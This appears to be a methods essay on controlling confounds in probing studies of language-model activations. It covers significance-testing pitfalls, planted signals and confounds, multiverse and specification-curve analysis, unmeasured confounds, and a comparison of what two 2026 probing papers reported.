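For step 3, many researchers test whether the classes differ significantly in, say, length, and dismiss length as a confound if the difference isn't significant. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, object that such a test is about the population from which the items came, whereas only the items used can affect the experiment's result. The test also can't show that a difference is absent, or whether a difference of a given size matters for the outcome.

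If a study has 20 prompts per class and the average prompt lengths differ by half a standard deviation, a t-test would detect the difference only about a third of the time, yet a classifier using only length could reach 60% accuracy. With 5,000 prompts per class, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would usually be significant, but the same classifier would reach only about 51%.

Sassenhagen and Alday surveyed articles published in *Brain & Language* from 2011 to early 2013 and found 86 that reported known properties of their stimuli or participants. Of these, 58 ran significance tests on those properties, and 47 of the 58 treated a non-significant result as proof of a match. They recommend matching as well as possible, reporting the size of the remaining differences, and including the confounds in the final statistical model.

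Raimondi and Gabbrielli relied on a test of this kind when they dismissed question length at p = 0.053. With 1,128 questions in six classes, either of the usual tests would give that p-value if class explained about 1% of the variance in length. That effect is small, so their conclusion about average length may still be right, but reporting the effect size would have been more convincing than the p-value. A classifier trained on length alone would be better still, because it could also detect differences in spread.

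### Planted signals and planted confounds

Researchers can test whether a control erases real effects or fails to remove false ones by planting a signal or a confound in the activations. They first shuffle the activations across prompts, as in the test for leakage, so that the activations carry no information about the target y or the confound c. They then add a·y times a chosen direction to each activation to plant a signal of known strength, or b·c times that direction to plant a confound, and run the rest of the analysis exactly as they would on the real data.

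The target-only and format-only features in the numerical example were deliberately built as cases of this kind, with a correlation of 0.6 between harmfulness and format. At a correlation of 0.95, only 25 of the 1,000 prompts break the pattern, and the controls perform very differently. The table shows expected accuracies for a single feature with a or b equal to 1, and standard errors for the small matched subset.

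| Control | Planted signal | Planted confound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 82% |
| Format regressed out | 53% | 50% |
| Matched subset of 50 prompts | 84% ± 5 | 50% ± 7 |
| Format regressed out, correlation of 1 | 50% | 50% |

Regressing out format removes the planted confound, but it also removes nearly all of the signal. After this regression, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the signal in 80% of experiments only if the signal were strong enough to give about 91% accuracy by itself. A researcher who gets chance accuracy after this regression can therefore rule out only a very strong signal.

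The matched subset passes both tests, but with large standard errors. Because the activations have thousands of dimensions, a probe trained on so few prompts would also find the signal less reliably. Researchers could measure how much less by planting the signal in shuffled real activations.

In the bottom row, the control gives a chance-level result in both cases, so it is uninformative. Sahoo and colleagues would have found that their regression was uninformative too if they had first planted a reasoning signal in their data.

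A planted confound has to resemble the suspected one. The confound in the table shifts the mean of the feature, which linear regression removes. Suppose format instead changes the spread, so that the feature has mean 0 in both formats but a standard deviation of 3 in lists and 1 in prose. Regression leaves this feature unchanged. If format and harmfulness have a correlation of 0.6, a nonlinear probe could use the spread to predict harmfulness with about 65% accuracy, although the feature contains no information about harmfulness beyond format. A researcher who planted only a shift in the mean would wrongly conclude that the control worked.

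### A table of controls by seeds

The next table shows an example report for the feature that encodes both harmfulness and format, with the correlation set back to 0.6. The accuracies for the five seeds are invented, but they vary about as much as one would expect with 200 test prompts, or 80 for the matched subset.

| Control | Planted signal | Planted confound | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
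|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 70% | 87% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 89% |
| Format regressed out | 71% | 50% | 72% | 68% | 74% | 70% | 69% |
| Matched subset | 84% | 50% | 79% | 70% | 75% | 69% | 78% |

Both controls reduce the planted confound to chance, and the real accuracy is at least 68% for each combination of control and seed. The conclusion that the activations carry information about harmfulness beyond format therefore holds in all of them.

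The results don't support two other conclusions. Regressing out format lowers the real probe's score by about 17 points, but it also lowers the score for the planted signal by 13, so the drop is poor evidence that the probe relied on format. The researcher also can't say that matching always gives the higher score, since the order reverses at seed 4.

If the main conclusion holds after matching but not after regression, researchers should report this and use the planted results to explain why.

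### Multiverse analysis

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016), a psychology paper, proposes a more general version of this table. It recommends listing every reasonable option at each step of preparing the data, then repeating the analysis for every consistent combination.

Steegen et al. demonstrated the method on two studies by Durante and colleagues, which had reported that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single or in a relationship. Five decisions were open, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" counts as single. To keep the options realistic, Steegen et al. took them from the original researchers' other publications where they could. The first study allowed 180 combinations, of which 120 remained after they dropped inconsistent ones, such as those that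 excluded women by their reported cycle length but estimated their next period from a computed length.

The original result in the first study had p = 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave p < 0.05. In the second study, 88 of 210 did. Steegen et al. plotted the p-values as a histogram to show how much the result varies, and as a grid with one cell per combination to show which choices cause the variation. In the second study, most of it came from the definitions of fertility and relationship status. Steegen et al. conclude that researchers should improve these measurements, for instance by rewording the ambiguous question about dating, so that fewer arbitrary choices remain.

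Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing a method because of its result, but it does not replace this analysis. As Steegen et al. point out, readers still see only one combination of choices and cannot tell whether another would have given a different result.

### Specification curves

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) adds a test of the whole set of analyses. The set includes only analyses that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. The upper panel of the plot shows the estimated effects in order of size, and marks below each estimate show which choices produced it. If all the estimates at one end share a choice, the reader can see that the result depends on that choice.

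Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They ran 1,728 versions of the analysis. Nearly all the estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant. To see what would happen if names had no effect, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and ran all 1,728 analyses on each shuffled dataset. At least 37 analyses were significant in 425 of the 500 datasets, so p = 0.85.

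Analyses of the same data tend to agree even when there is no effect, so their agreement can be weak evidence. In a second example, a field experiment on hiring, applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls from employers in all 90 analyses, but the joint test on the sign alone gave p = 0.125. The stronger evidence was that the effect was significant in 85 of the 90 analyses, which happened in fewer than 0.2% of the shuffled datasets.

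Ordinary label shuffling is unsuitable for probes because a set that includes uncontrolled probes could give a significant result because of format alone. Shuffling the harmfulness labels separately among lists and among prose prompts tests whether the activations predict harmfulness beyond what format predicts. When harmfulness and format coincide completely, this shuffle changes nothing and p is always 1, which is correct because the data can't separate the two.

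Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole set of analyses in advance. This protects against selective reporting without making the conclusion depend on one arbitrary choice.

### Do poor analyses dilute the set?

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that a large set of analyses can hide a real effect. Suppose an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is better justified every time. Only one of the 32 combinations, or 3%, then includes the better option for every decision. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%. The average over such a set provides little information about the effect, even though the size of the set makes the result look authoritative.

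They therefore ask researchers to justify treating options as interchangeable. Applied to probing, their distinctions might give the following:

| Decision | Relation between the options | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Which seed divides the prompts into folds | Equivalent | Include all in one set |
| Regression on the whole dataset or within folds | The whole-data version is biased | Drop it |
| Residual or direct effect | Different questions | Report separately |
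| Last token or average over tokens | Often uncertain | Explore, and label as exploratory |

Three of More and colleagues' eight pipelines for brain scans, for example, used whole-data regression, which can push accuracy below chance. An average over all eight would therefore have understated what the scans contain. Dropping those three is legitimate because the reason for dropping them does not depend on the result.

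Simonsohn and colleagues would accept most of this objection, since their method already excludes analyses that the researcher considers invalid. They expect experts to disagree about which analyses are valid. A specification curve shows whether two researchers disagree in this way or have merely picked different results from the same valid set.

*What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, argues that whether two analyses are equivalent depends on the researcher's knowledge. Without a plan made in advance, a researcher could declare analyses non-equivalent because they gave unwelcome answers. Planted data help because, before seeing any real scores, researchers can exclude controls that erase the planted signal or preserve the planted confound.

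Rohrer and colleagues nevertheless share the concern about mixing questions. They cite Auspurg's 2025 critique of a multiverse study that reported highly variable results. Once Auspurg specified the quantity to be estimated, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation. Rohrer and colleagues also warn readers not to treat the share of analyses that agree as the probability that a conclusion is true. If a probing result survives nine of ten controls but fails the only one that removes the relevant confound, the other nine are irrelevant.

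### Confounds that nobody measured

No analysis can control for a variable that is missing from the data. In *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, Press (2025) demonstrates the danger by testing a deliberately implausible hypothesis, that drinking alcohol directly leads people to misuse inhalants such as glue and spray paint. He applied a standard logistic regression to a US survey of 56,705 people.

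Alcohol use still predicted the use of all 11 inhalants after he controlled for age, income, education, health and other background variables. Adding marijuana use as a confound left seven significant associations, adding seven hallucinogens left four, and adding cigarettes left three. By then he had regressed out more than 20 variables and could find no other plausible ones in the survey. The three remaining associations could be real, but a tendency to seek thrills, which the survey did not measure directly, is a more likely explanation.

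Press then simulated a population in which the explanation is certain. Each person has one hidden trait that influences all their answers, and no answer affects another. Regressing out some of the answers weakens the false association between two others but does not remove it. For linear regression, the remainder is easy to calculate. If every pair of answers has correlation r, then after regressing out m of them the standardised coefficient is

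r/(1 + m·r).

With r = 0.15, the coefficient starts at 0.15 and is still 0.0375 after controlling for 20 confounds. With 50,000 people, that is about eight times its standard error, and a larger sample would only make the false result more significant. The control therefore fails this planted-confound test. Press also ran a version with a real effect added.

The same can happen in a probing study if prompts from two sources differ in length, vocabulary and punctuation. Regressing out all three can still leave much of the difference between the sources, because each variable reflects only part of it. Press considers it a danger sign when an association keeps shrinking as more confounds enter the regression, so it helps to report the score after each addition. A steady score does not rule out a hidden confound, since the added variables may have little to do with it. Testing on new sources,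 with several sources per class, addresses the problem more directly.

### What two probing papers reported

Two papers from 2026 illustrate what researchers report in practice, though two are far too few to describe the field.

| | Raimondi and Gabbrielli | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text baselines | TF-IDF and sentence embeddings | TF-IDF on the scenario |
| Uninformative baselines | None reported | Shuffled labels, random projections |
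| Test data | Folds balanced by class | Unseen types of scenario for constructed stories, random folds for real ones |
| Steering compared with | Unsteered model | Unsteered model, random direction, direction from shuffled labels |

Yu and colleagues used the broader set of controls, but their text baseline received only the story. They asked about several people in the same constructed story, and the probe read the activations after the model had reasoned about the person in question. The probe's advantage over the baseline may therefore come partly from the text of the question and the reasoning, which the baseline did not receive.

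In their steering test, they counted a question as a success only if the judgment moved the predicted way, relative to the comparison, for every sign of the intervention they tried. A direction passed if it succeeded on significantly more than half the questions against each of the three comparisons. At 60% of the models' depth, 33 of 50 settings passed. The failures are harder to interpret than the passes, because a direction that moved 40% of judgments as predicted and none the other way would also fail.

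Raimondi and Gabbrielli measured the effect of steering mainly with the probe itself. Their steering direction was the difference between the mean activations of two levels of thinking, so adding it should raise the probe's predicted level almost by construction. In one deep layer, the predicted level rose while the model's text broke down into repeated words. They acknowledge that a shift in the probe's prediction is not enough to establish a causal effect. They add examples of the model's answers, but no independent score.

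Raimondi and Gabbrielli do not report how many seeds they used. Five other studies from 2026, including *The Confidence Manifold* and Jiang's, used three to five seeds.

Neither Raimondi and Gabbrielli nor Yu and colleagues mention in the main text a preregistered plan. Yu and colleagues derived the expected direction of each steering effect from psychological theory, which limits how freely they could interpret the results but not their choice of layers, intervention strengths or baselines. A preregistered plan would fix those choices.
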